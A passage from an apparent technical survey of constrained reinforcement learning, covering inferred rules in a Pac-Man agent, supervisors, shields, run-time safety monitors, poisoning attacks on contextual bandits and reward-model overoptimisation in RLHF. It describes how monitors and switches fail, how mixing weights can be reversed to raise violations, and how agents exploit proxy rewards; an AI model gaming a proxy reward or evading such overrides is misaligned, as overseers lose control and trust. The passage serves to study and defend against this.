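Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as comparable to the agent trained with a penalty. The two are comparable in total violations but not in points. The agent with the penalty kept 93% of the points, while equal mixing lost almost half of them and scored only slightly better than random play. The coin toss may explain this loss, because a plan that needs ten particular choices in a row will rarely succeed if a classifier with no information about the plan makes half of them.

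Run-time mixing works better than a penalty during training for reducing a single type of violation. The classifier alone halved killing relative to random play, which the penalty didn't do, but the classifier scored no more points than a random player. Targeting one type of violation can make another more common. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games.

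The method can also increase violations. When Mujtaba and colleagues used the classifiers to encourage violations in the agents trained with a penalty, killing and deception rose almost to the level of agents trained only for points. Anyone who can change the mixing weights can therefore undo much of the effect of the earlier training.

*Patronus* (Sagar) adjusts the action values during training instead. A language model labels game situations on five moral dimensions, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal, and the agent subtracts a weighted penalty from the Q-value of each action. Changing the weights produces different moral profiles. Sagar reports a large drop in immoral behavior with no loss of task performance. However, the penalty is the weighted vices minus the weighted virtues, so with equal weights an action that is both harmful and loyal has no penalty. A designer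 who regards harm as a hard constraint would need to exclude it from this sum.

### A learned switch or a written rule

The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues filters out forbidden moves and doesn't weigh the rule against the score at all. Its rules are in *deontic logic*, a formal language for obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The "vegan" rule is a single line:

F(eat(pacman, ghost))

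F means "forbidden". The game has no action called "eat", so further rules define which moves count as eating. For example, moving north counts if a ghost is scared and is within one step of the cell to the north. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the ghost may move away.

A program called a theorem prover applies these rules to the current positions and works out which moves they forbid. The logic is *defeasible*, meaning that a more specific rule can override a general one, so a designer can add an exception without rewriting the other rules. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and keeps the move with the highest score. This treats all norms as equally serious, so a move that breaks one grave norm can score higher than a move that breaks two trivial ones, unless the designer changes the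 scoring.

The supervisor's rules can provide the kind of justification that Neufeld and colleagues find lacking in the orchestrator's learned switching. For example, moving north is forbidden because a scared ghost is in range to the north, moving there counts as eating it, and eating ghosts is forbidden. A person can check each step and correct any that is wrong. The orchestrator's equivalent is that π_C had a higher predicted value at this distance from the ghost. But the supervisor's justifications cover only the moves it rules out, and the policy's Q-values still determine the choice among the permitted moves.

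This kind of supervisor requires someone to know the norms before writing them down. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on it and acknowledges this problem, adding that it may be even harder to find the reasons why a norm doesn't apply in a particular case. Alcaraz's design has several advisors, representing parties such as the user and the manufacturer, that argue about whether a norm applies. A separate algorithm extracts the arguments from data, so the system learns some of what people would otherwise have to write down, in a form they can read.

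The supervisor also has a practical weakness, because the policy underneath it never learned to play under the rule. In later tests, the supervisor stopped Pac-Man from eating capsules, so that ghosts would never become edible. Winning doesn't require capsules, but the agent won only 14% of its games, compared with about 91% under the ordinary vegan rule. The policy kept ranking the forbidden move toward a capsule first, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. The capsules also became obstacles, which gave the ghosts more places to trap Pac-Man. A constraint policy has an advantage because it has learned to play without the forbidden moves.

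A designer could combine the two approaches by inferring a constraint from demonstrations, having someone who knows the domain check it and write it as a norm, and then training the policy with the supervisor already in place. This would be easy in Pac-Man, where the large negative weight belongs to a feature called "ghosts eaten". It would be much harder for a rule like the safe gap between merging cars.

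## Passing control between policies without breaking the rule

π_C and π_R can each play well alone and still play badly together, because each learned to play whole games and not to take over from the other halfway through. A designer therefore has to check the moments when control changes hands as well as the two policies.

### Values that ignore the switch

The training signal for the Pac-Man orchestrator has this weakness because V_C and V_R each assume that a single policy makes every later move. Both values are wrong if the agent switches between the policies.

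In an invented example, π_R takes an 8-step detour to a capsule because eating two scared ghosts afterward would earn 400 points. Pac-Man eats the capsule, the orchestrator hands control to π_C, and π_C leaves the ghosts alone. The agent has lost 8 points for nothing. Yet at λ = 0.4, where game points have a weight of 0.6, the training signal credits the detour with 0.6 × 400 = 240 points (ignoring discounting) for ghosts that the agent never eats.

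Eight points hardly matter in a game worth more than a thousand. The bigger problem is that the capsule starts 40 frames in which the agent can break the rule, and the agent had little reason to eat it.

Noothigattu and colleagues don't report whether this happened. Their partial list of features for π_R includes nothing about capsules, so π_R may have eaten capsules mainly when they were in its path.

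*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the same error in a more general setting. The agent has several *advisors*, each of which estimates Q-values for one part of the reward, and it takes the action with the highest weighted total. If each advisor estimates its values as though it will control all later actions, the total is too high wherever the advisors disagree, because it adds up each advisor's best outcome even though no single course of action may achieve them all.

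In the simplest case, an agent can reach one of two goals, each worth 1, or wait. Reaching either goal ends the run. With γ = 0.9, each advisor values waiting at 0.9, because its own goal will still be available on the next step. The advisors' values add up to 1.8 for waiting but only 1 for going to either goal. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and never reaches either goal.

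Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with one advisor for each possible fruit. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made it play almost optimally, but a low γ shrinks distant rewards so much that a little noise hides them.

In their better solution, each advisor estimates the value of what the whole agent will actually do. If every advisor sees the full state, this leads to the optimal policy for the combined reward. In Pac-Boy, an agent using this method played almost optimally at γ = 0.9 and coped much better with noise.

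For the Pac-Man orchestrator, the equivalent would be to replace V_C and V_R with estimates of the two rewards that the switching agent goes on to collect. This would remove the false credit of 240 points. However, the optimality proof wouldn't apply to an orchestrator that sees only the distance to the nearest scared ghost. π_R would still head for the capsule, because the change affects only the orchestrator. Correcting that would require retraining π_R with the switch in place.

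### Two safe routes and a collision

Bad switching can also cause a violation that neither policy would cause alone. Suppose a car is 10 m from an obstacle 5 m wide and moves forward 1 m per step. One policy steers half a meter left at each step, and the other half a meter right. Either policy alone passes the obstacle with 2.5 m to spare. If they alternate, the car hits the middle of the obstacle. If a coin toss picks the policy at each step, the car hits the obstacle 89% of the time.

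de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, produced a crash like this in simulation. They trained a vehicle to steer around an obstacle, and it learned to pass on the left if it started left of center and on the right if it started right of center. They then added a small error to the measured position. Vehicles that started well to one side still got past, but one that started in the center kept changing direction and crashed.

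They fixed this with *hysteresis*, which means switching at one point and switching back at another. They divided the space into two overlapping regions, trained a policy for each, and let a policy keep control until the vehicle left its region. The overlap has to be wide enough that measurement errors can't carry the reading from one edge to the other. With the same errors as before, the vehicle got past the obstacle from every starting point they tested.

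*A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) applies hysteresis to a pair of controllers more like π_R and π_C. One heads for the goal and the other follows the boundary of an obstacle. The paper proves that an agent switching between them this way avoids the obstacle, but the proof covers only a round obstacle and an agent that can change its velocity instantly.

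Control theorists have long studied a related problem. A controller is *stable* if it brings a system back to its target after a disturbance. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* notes that a system can become unstable through switching even if every controller is stable on its own. A small example shows how. Let x and y be two errors that should both be zero:

Controller A: new x = 2y, new y = 0

Controller B: new x = 0, new y = 2x

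Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. But if the errors start at x = 0 and y = 1 and the controllers alternate, beginning with A, the error grows to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The usual remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, which is how long each controller must stay in control before the next switch. In the example, two steps are enough. *Adaptive Control* (2024) states that for linear systems, if all the controllers are stable, some minimum dwell time always makes the switching stable. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits the idea to Morse and Hespanha, who also showed that a long *average* time between switches can be enough.

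A dwell time can cause violations when switching is meant to enforce a rule. If π_R must keep control for three more steps after Pac-Man eats a capsule, Pac-Man may eat a ghost during those steps. It seems better to let π_C take over at once and apply the dwell time only before control returns to π_R.

### The condition for a safe handover

Control must pass to π_C while π_C itself can still avoid a violation. The states from which it can are usually only some of those outside the backward reachable tube, because a state is outside the tube if at least one policy can avoid a violation from there.

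For example, a car moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. But if π_C learned from gentle drivers and never brakes harder than 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop the car. If π_C takes control 30 m from a wall, the car hits the wall at about 13 m/s, even though the brakes could have stopped it in time.

Learning from demonstrations makes this gap more likely. Careful drivers rarely approach a wall at speed, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of emergency braking. π_R may then hand over control in the kind of state that the demonstrators avoided.

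A designer can move the handover earlier or make π_C better at recovering. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) automates the second option. The method starts from a small set of states that a backup controller can keep safe, then searches for a larger set and a controller that can bring the system back from it. The search requires a polynomial model of the system and may stop before finding the largest possible set.

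### Run-time assurance

Engineers who can't prove that a main controller is safe often add a monitor and a simpler backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from May 2016 in which the main controller was a student pilot. He passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the plane dived from above 17,000 feet. An automatic system detected that the plane was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the plane recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

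With π_R as the main controller and π_C as the backup, the monitor would repeat these steps:

1. Predict the state that π_R's next move would lead to.
2. Simulate π_C from that state for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated run breaks no rule and ends in a known safe state, make π_R's move.
4. Otherwise, make π_C's move.

The known safe states form a *backup set*, where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely without breaking the rule. Examples are a parked car and a plane circling at a safe height.

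This procedure satisfies the handover condition because the agent moves only if π_C has a safe continuation from the resulting state. If the next move fails the check, the agent can still follow that continuation. The guarantee holds however badly π_R behaves, so a designer can retrain π_R without repeating the safety proof.

π_C doesn't have to be reliable either. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup can be a neural network that nobody has verified, because the monitor checks each plan before relying on it. If the network fails to produce a new safe plan, the agent follows the last one that passed. This suits a policy learned from demonstrations well.

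The guarantee requires a model that closely matches the real system, a starting state from which π_C is safe, and a backup set. A cautious designer can simulate a range of outcomes instead of one, but the monitor will then intervene more often. Predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they go. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a related method, the *predictive safety filter*, which plans a short safe trajectory at run time instead of requiring a large precomputed safe set.

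In Pac-Man, standing still isn't safe, because a scared ghost can walk into the player. A better backup set might be the states with no scared ghost, provided π_C then avoids any remaining capsule. Before π_R ate a capsule, the monitor would simulate π_C for the next 40 frames. Because the ghosts' moves aren't fully predictable, it would have to check many possible continuations. Checking only a sample of them would give an estimate of the risk rather than a guarantee.

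Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish two ways of returning control. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as the danger condition ends, which can cause rapid switching. A *latched* system waits until a separate condition is met. For example, the F-16 system holds its maneuver until the plane is clear of the ground.

### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) work out in advance which actions are safe. The designer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, and supplies a model of the environment. The model can be crude, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

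An algorithm then treats the problem as a game that the environment wins if the agent breaks the rule. It finds the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can obey the rule whatever the environment does. The *shield* is a program that blocks any action that could take the agent out of this region. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

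One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because 6 liters could flow in before the valve can close again. Including a minimum dwell time like this one in the rule is a good way to handle it, because the algorithm then allows for the delay.

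Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real environment behaves as the model allows, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. A cruder model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

In tests on grids and a simulated car, computing a shield took two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In every test, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The grid tests, however, used an exact model of the environment.

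The winning region can include states from which some other strategy is safe but π_C is not. The shield therefore has to check both policies, because a violation could still occur if a designer shields only π_R and then hands control to π_C.

A shield also looks further ahead than the normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues, which checks only the next move and may leave Pac-Man trapped between two scared ghosts. A shield would have to prevent this, if necessary by keeping Pac-Man away from the capsule. This could be very restrictive if the ghosts in the model can move in any direction at any time.

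### Guarantees for an inferred rule

Run-time assurance and shielding guarantee only that the agent obeys the rule they are given. If that rule was inferred from demonstrations, the guarantee does not cover the demonstrator's real rule. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the inferred set contains every forbidden state, even a perfect monitor justifies only 90% confidence that the agent will obey the real rule.

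A missed constraint leads the monitor to approve violations. A false constraint may block π_C's escape route, so control passes earlier than necessary, or it may leave no permitted action. Enlarging the forbidden set by a safety margin helps if the inferred boundary is slightly wrong, but not if inference missed a rule entirely.

Another difficulty in the Pac-Man experiment is that the inferred constraint is a set of weights, while a monitor needs a clear line between allowed and forbidden behavior. Both eating a ghost and losing the game have negative weights, so someone has to decide that eating a ghost is a violation and losing is just a bad result.

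Errors in the inferred rule can matter a great deal in practice, as the drone crashes in Yang and Sibai's experiment show.

The filter may also be learned, which adds another source of error. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for a simulated car. One uses a neural network to estimate whether a state is safe. It can greatly reduce violations during training, but it has no formal guarantee. The other simulates what would happen next, and it has a guarantee on these tasks because the car is known to be safe once it stops. So checking a learned policy by simulation seems better than checking it with a learned filter, at least where a good simulator and a safe stopping state exist.

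In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) have robots infer constraints by watching other robots that already use safety filters. A robot that suddenly deviates from its course may have detected an obstacle that the observer can't see. The paper gives conditions under which the observer can infer the constraint, proves that the estimate converges, and reports tests of the method on four-legged robots.

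Their method relies on the known structure of a safety filter, and people don't have one. It also guarantees safe planning only if filters begin to intervene far enough from the constraint. A robot that swerves at the last moment may give others too little warning.

### Tests for handovers

Ordinary test games say little about handovers because each game contains so few. With the switching pattern that the Pac-Man agent learned, 100 games include at most 200 handovers to π_C, since the maze has only two capsules. A builder can test them more directly in a simulator:

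1. Save the states in which π_C takes over, and run π_C alone from them. It takes 299 independent runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the risk per handover is below 1%.
2. Delay each handover by one, two and then three steps. If a single step of delay causes violations, the agent has almost no safety margin.
3. Force the policies to alternate at every step, then every three steps, then every ten. If the agent stalls or breaks the rule only when switching is fast, add hysteresis or a waiting time before control returns to π_R.
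4. Add small errors to the context near the switching point and count the switches. A large increase means that the orchestrator is too sensitive to noise.
5. Compare the values used to train the orchestrator with the rewards that the switching agent actually collects. In Pac-Man, also count the steps spent on detours to capsules after which the agent eats no ghosts.
6. At each handover, run a second copy of the game in which π_R keeps control. If this copy rarely breaks the rule, many of the handovers are false alarms. These matter when people can turn the system off: during development of the F-16 system, one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.
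7. Repeat the first test with several plausible versions of the inferred constraint, and count violations of each version separately. If π_C is safe under one version and not under another, collect demonstrations that show which version is right before relying on the handover.

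## How a learned switch can be exploited

Failures at a handover are mostly accidents, whereas something pushes the agent toward the weaknesses in this section. Training may lead the agent to a constraint violation that earns more reward, or a person may alter the numbers that the switch relies on.

### A weighted constraint has a price

At λ = 0.4, the orchestrator of Noothigattu and colleagues leaves ghosts alone, but only because a ghost is worth so little. The inferred penalty for eating one is about 930 after rescaling. If a ghost earns R points and nothing else matters, eating it pays when

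0.6 × R > 0.4 × 930, so R > 620

The agent therefore refuses a 200-point ghost but would accept a 700-point one. In general, it violates the constraint when doing so earns more than 930 × λ / (1 − λ) points. This threshold is 3,720 points at λ = 0.8 and about 92,000 at λ = 0.99. Only at λ = 1 will no number of points lead to a violation, because the game score then no longer counts.

This one-step calculation is approximate. By the formula, a ghost would have to be worth 255 points for the agent to eat it at λ = 0.215, but in the experiment the agent still ate 200-point ghosts at that setting. If the error is similar at λ = 0.4, the real threshold is probably between 480 and 560 points. Noothigattu and colleagues observed the sudden change near λ = 0.22 by varying λ, but they did not vary the value of a ghost, so the agent's response to other ghost values is a prediction.

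A ghost's point value affects the switch only during training. If a 700-point ghost appeared only after training, the switch wouldn't react, because its context doesn't include what a ghost is worth. For the same reason, it can learn only from the ghosts' average value. If one ghost were worth 200 points during training and the other 1,100, the average would be 650, and the agent would probably learn to eat both.

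Letting the penalty grow with the reward is an easy partial repair. If a designer raised the value of a ghost and then rescaled the inferred weights to match the game's weights again, the penalty would rise too. By the same one-step account, a ghost would then have to be worth about 1,060 points at λ = 0.4, instead of 620, before the agent would eat it. Above λ ≈ 0.57, no value would be high enough. This works only if someone notices that the reward has changed and rescales the weights before retraining the switch.

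### Emergencies, budgets, priorities and bans

A weighted constraint, which a large enough reward can override, is sometimes useful. An ambulance carrying a patient should sometimes cross a red light, and an agent that could never break the rule would wait. But whether the agent breaks the rule depends on the size of the reward, not the reason for it, so a delivery van with a large enough bonus for arriving early would cross the same light. A weighted constraint handles emergencies well only if no other situation ever produces a reward that large.

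A *cost budget* limits how often violations happen instead of penalizing each one. If the budget allows one ghost every two games, raising the value of a ghost from 200 to 10,000 points doesn't let the agent eat any more ghosts. But the agent uses its budget wherever violations earn the most reward, whether or not they are justified, and it will use the whole budget even for a small gain. If one trip in a thousand is a real emergency, a budget of one violation per thousand trips allows the right number of violations, but nothing reserves that violation for the emergency.

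A *strict priority order* compares expected violations first and uses the task reward only to break ties, so no reward can outweigh a violation. When every option breaks the rule, the agent still picks the least bad one. But the order ignores how much reward the agent gives up to avoid a violation. An agent that followed it would lose the game for certain rather than accept a 0.1% chance of eating a ghost. Learned estimates of expected violations are also almost never exactly equal, so small errors in them would decide most moves and the score would rarely matter. Treating nearly equal estimates as ties fixes this, but the permitted difference then works like a small budget for violations.

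An *outright ban* removes forbidden actions altogether, so the agent cannot use them even in an emergency that the rule didn't anticipate. It may also leave the agent with no allowed action. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield that only has to avoid bad states can block every action, so they require that the agent can still reach its goal. A ban can also be too cautious. In one of their tasks, where an agent has to get past a faster robot, the shield blocked moves with a very low chance of collision and improved the agent's results only slightly.

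| Method | Response to a 200-point ghost | Response to a 10,000-point ghost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, λ = 0.4 | Leaves it | Eats it | Any limit on the number of violations |
| Budget of one ghost per two games | Eats one every two games | Eats one every two games | Any link between violations and good reasons |
| Strict priority | Leaves it if possible | Leaves it if possible | Proportion between small risks and large losses |
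| Ban | Leaves it | Leaves it | Unforeseen exceptions, and sometimes any permitted move |

These are the results each method should give in theory. In practice, many algorithms enforce a budget or a hard limit by adjusting a penalty, and until that penalty is high enough, a policy can still gain by breaking the constraint. In *ILCL*, a simulated gripper had to push a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping the right surfaces in contact. Training was supposed to rule out violations of the learned constraint, but when the hole had a new tilt, the policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs. *ILCL* attributes this partly to the penalty method, which let high rewards outweigh the constraint. Most of the violations were small, and a run counted as a violation if it broke the rule at even one time step.

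A serious rule seems best handled as a ban with written exceptions and a priority order for situations where every action breaks the rule. The ambulance exception then depends on carrying a patient, not on a number of points. A weight suits minor rules that a large enough benefit justifies breaking.

### Violations outside the context

The Pac-Man orchestrator's only input is the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so it can't respond to a violation unrelated to that distance.

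Suppose the demonstrators also avoided one corridor, and the inferred reward included a penalty of 500 for entering it. When no ghost is scared, the context is the same everywhere in the maze, so the orchestrator has to use one policy throughout and can't learn to use π_C only near the corridor. If π_R enters the corridor on 2% of the steps when no ghost is scared, the average penalty is 10 per step. At λ = 0.4, the orchestrator then chooses π_C only if π_R earns less than about 7 more game points per step than π_C does.

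Nobody seems to have tested a second rule like this one. But even under the existing rule, the distance fails to predict one violation, which occurs when Pac-Man eats a capsule and a ghost in a single move.

The problem is common in other uses of bandits. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) lists unobserved features and measurement errors among the reasons a bandit's model of its rewards can be wrong. *Learning with Incomplete Context* (2025) uses a pretrained model to fill in missing features. Its regret bound has the usual term, which grows like d√T for d features and T rounds, plus a term for errors in the filled-in values. Filling in values helps when a sensor fails, but not when the designer never thought to include the feature.

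For the Pac-Man agent, a better context would include the inferred reward lost by following π_R:

Q_C(s, a_C) − Q_C(s, a_R)

This gap should be large near any violation that the inferred reward penalizes, anywhere in the maze, and the agent can calculate it from the Q-values it already has. But the gap wouldn't reveal a violation that the inferred reward doesn't penalize.

### Corrupted contexts and rewards

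Even a well-chosen context can be wrong if a sensor is faulty or someone has tampered with it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) proved that an attacker who changes the rewards or contexts can misdirect standard linear contextual bandits almost all the time, even if the total size of the changes grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

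That result concerns bandits that are still learning. If a designer stops training the switch before deploying it, later changes to the rewards can't affect it, but a false context can still lead it to choose the wrong policy at that moment.

Several newer algorithms limit the damage during learning. They measure corruption by a total C, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

- Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, cover corrupted contexts as well as corrupted rewards. Their algorithm tries different guesses about C and explores more when it assumes more corruption.
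- Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, adapt Thompson sampling, the method behind the Pac-Man orchestrator. Their version gives less weight to observations that could have an unusually large effect on the estimates.
- Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, also allow for noise that occasionally takes extreme values, and the work per round doesn't grow as data accumulate.

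The table gives the main terms in the bounds on total regret, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Corruption covered | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rewards or contexts, C unknown | √d × (C + 1) × T^(3/4) |
| Xu and colleagues | Rewards, C known | d^(3/2) × (√T + C) |
| Xu and colleagues | Rewards, C unknown but at most √T | d^(3/2) × √T |
| Tani and Futami | Rewards, C known, noise with limited variance | d × (√T + C) |

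Covering contexts loosens the regret bound. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while √T is 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound of Ding and colleagues is also informative only if the corruption C is well below T^(1/4), which is 10 here. Above that level, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret.

The robust algorithms may do better in practice. Xu and colleagues ran simulations with five options, five features, 5,000 rounds and a total corruption of 200. The standard algorithms almost never found the best option, while the robust ones found it nearly every time after an early period of learning.

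None of these guarantees covers the Pac-Man switch. Like the original guarantee of Agrawal and Goyal, they assume linear payoffs, and Xu and colleagues say that their work doesn't extend to Markov decision processes. Low total regret also doesn't rule out a serious violation, since eating one ghost in 10,000 steps would hardly change the total. The better fix is a separate monitor that can overrule the switch, like the run-time monitors described in the previous section. The monitor needs its own measurements, because an error in a shared distance reading would affect both.

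### Optimizing a frozen penalty

The inferred penalty is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the demonstrators' real rule. Anwar and colleagues' alternating loop keeps correcting this proxy as new policies expose gaps in it.

The Pac-Man design has no such correction once the switch starts learning. Noothigattu and colleagues fix the inferred weights before that point, and no later step compares the combined agent's games with the demonstrations.

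A frozen estimate is risky because an optimizer tends to pick options whose penalties are underestimated. Suppose ten plans break a rule equally badly, and the estimated penalty for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50 points. On average, the plan with the lowest estimated penalty will look about 77 points better than it is. With 100 plans, the difference rises to about 125 points. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors, even though the estimates are no less accurate.

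The Pac-Man switch can explore only a limited range of behaviors, because it just chooses between two already trained policies based on one distance. The published results don't show it exploiting an error in the penalty. A single policy trained on the combined reward would have far more freedom to do so, as would an orchestrator with many policies and a large context.

*ILCL* provides the closest recent evidence about inferred constraints. One of its rules was to visit a red, a green and a blue area in turn. The experimenters froze each learned constraint or reward and used it to train new policies in new environments. With the five older methods, these policies broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one method on a surface-wiping task, where the agent often got stuck at the start.

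These failures don't all come from optimization. The older constraint methods can't represent order in time, so they had high violation rates in the original surroundings too. A smaller check isolates the gap between the learned and true rules more clearly. For one constraint from each of four tasks, the paper examined 1,000 runs that obeyed the constraint *ILCL* had learned. On average, 7.8% of them still broke the true rule, with none doing so for wiping and 18.5% for visiting the areas in order.

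Much more evidence comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and training then improves the language model's score on the reward model. Like the Pac-Man penalty, the reward model is a proxy learned from human behavior. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether updating the reward model helps. They replaced human judges with a much larger reward model so that they could measure the "true" score. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest answers, trained a new reward model and optimized the language model again.

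Updating the proxy reduced the gap between its score and the true score, but a small gap remained after four rounds under every design choice tested. Most methods improved little after the third round. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far training could go. Language models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

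*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) suggests why reward model updates can fall short. By the time a new reward model corrects an overestimate, the policy may have moved to another area where the reward model has little data. The paper proposes making the policy's training account for the policy's effect on later reward models.

Stopping training early is a simpler option. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generation, observes that optimizing a learned reward usually improves the true objective only briefly before quality falls. However, stopping too soon leaves the policy undertrained, and choosing when to stop requires an independent measure of quality.

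*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) keeps the proxy fixed and restricts the policy instead. It gives the lowest possible value to any action with zero probability under the behavior in the training data. Applied literally to the Pac-Man recordings, this rule would exclude no moves in the states they cover, because the demonstrator sometimes moved at random and could have made any move. A cutoff of a few percent would exclude most accidental moves, but also harmless moves that the demonstrator rarely made.

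Updating the penalty seems the best fix for the Pac-Man agent. After training the switch, a designer could record the combined agent's games, have someone who knows the rule look for violations, and refit only the penalty, using the games from every round. The designer would then retrain π_C and the switch. The agent should play these trial games in a simulator, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, exploration in the real world can be unsafe.

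### Policies that learn beside a switch

A reward policy that trains while a switch or shield corrects it may come to depend on the corrections. Carr and colleagues measured this on six small grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or avoiding patrolling robots, where the agent couldn't observe the full state. In some runs they turned the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, and in others they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

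The table gives the number of violations for one learning algorithm, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode could have at most one violation.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Turned off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Turned off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield suddenly left the agent with a hundred times as many violations as removing it gradually. Carr and colleagues explain that an agent remembers some good decisions from its time with the shield, but still has to learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself. Gradual removal lets it experience the bad results of a few forbidden actions while the shield still blocks most. Even after sudden removal, the agent had half as many violations as one that never had a shield.

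These results show reliance on a shield that blocks actions, but they don't show how a reward policy would develop beside a learned switch like the Pac-Man orchestrator. Nobody seems to have run that experiment. In relevant theoretical work, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved that the learning rule determines whether an agent takes overrides into account, and that some rules, including Q-learning, ignore them.

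The Pac-Man policies finished training before the orchestrator began to learn, so they could not adapt to it. But the agent still depends completely on the switch, because π_R never learned the rule.

Langlois and Everitt's result also complicates any attempt to stop π_R's detours to capsules by retraining it with the switch in place. Ordinary Q-learning would still value scared ghosts as if π_R could eat them. A learning rule that accounts for the switch could remove the detours, but the designer would then have to check how else the policy had changed.

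The safest approach is to train π_R separately and keep the switch or monitor on whenever violations matter. If π_R has to train with the switch, the designer should test the new policy in a simulator with the switch on, off and failing at random, and count violations with a measure that neither the policy nor the switch used in training. Gradually removing the switch is worth trying if it might fail or be turned off. This should also happen in a simulator, because even the gradual method of Carr and colleagues caused 27 violations during training.
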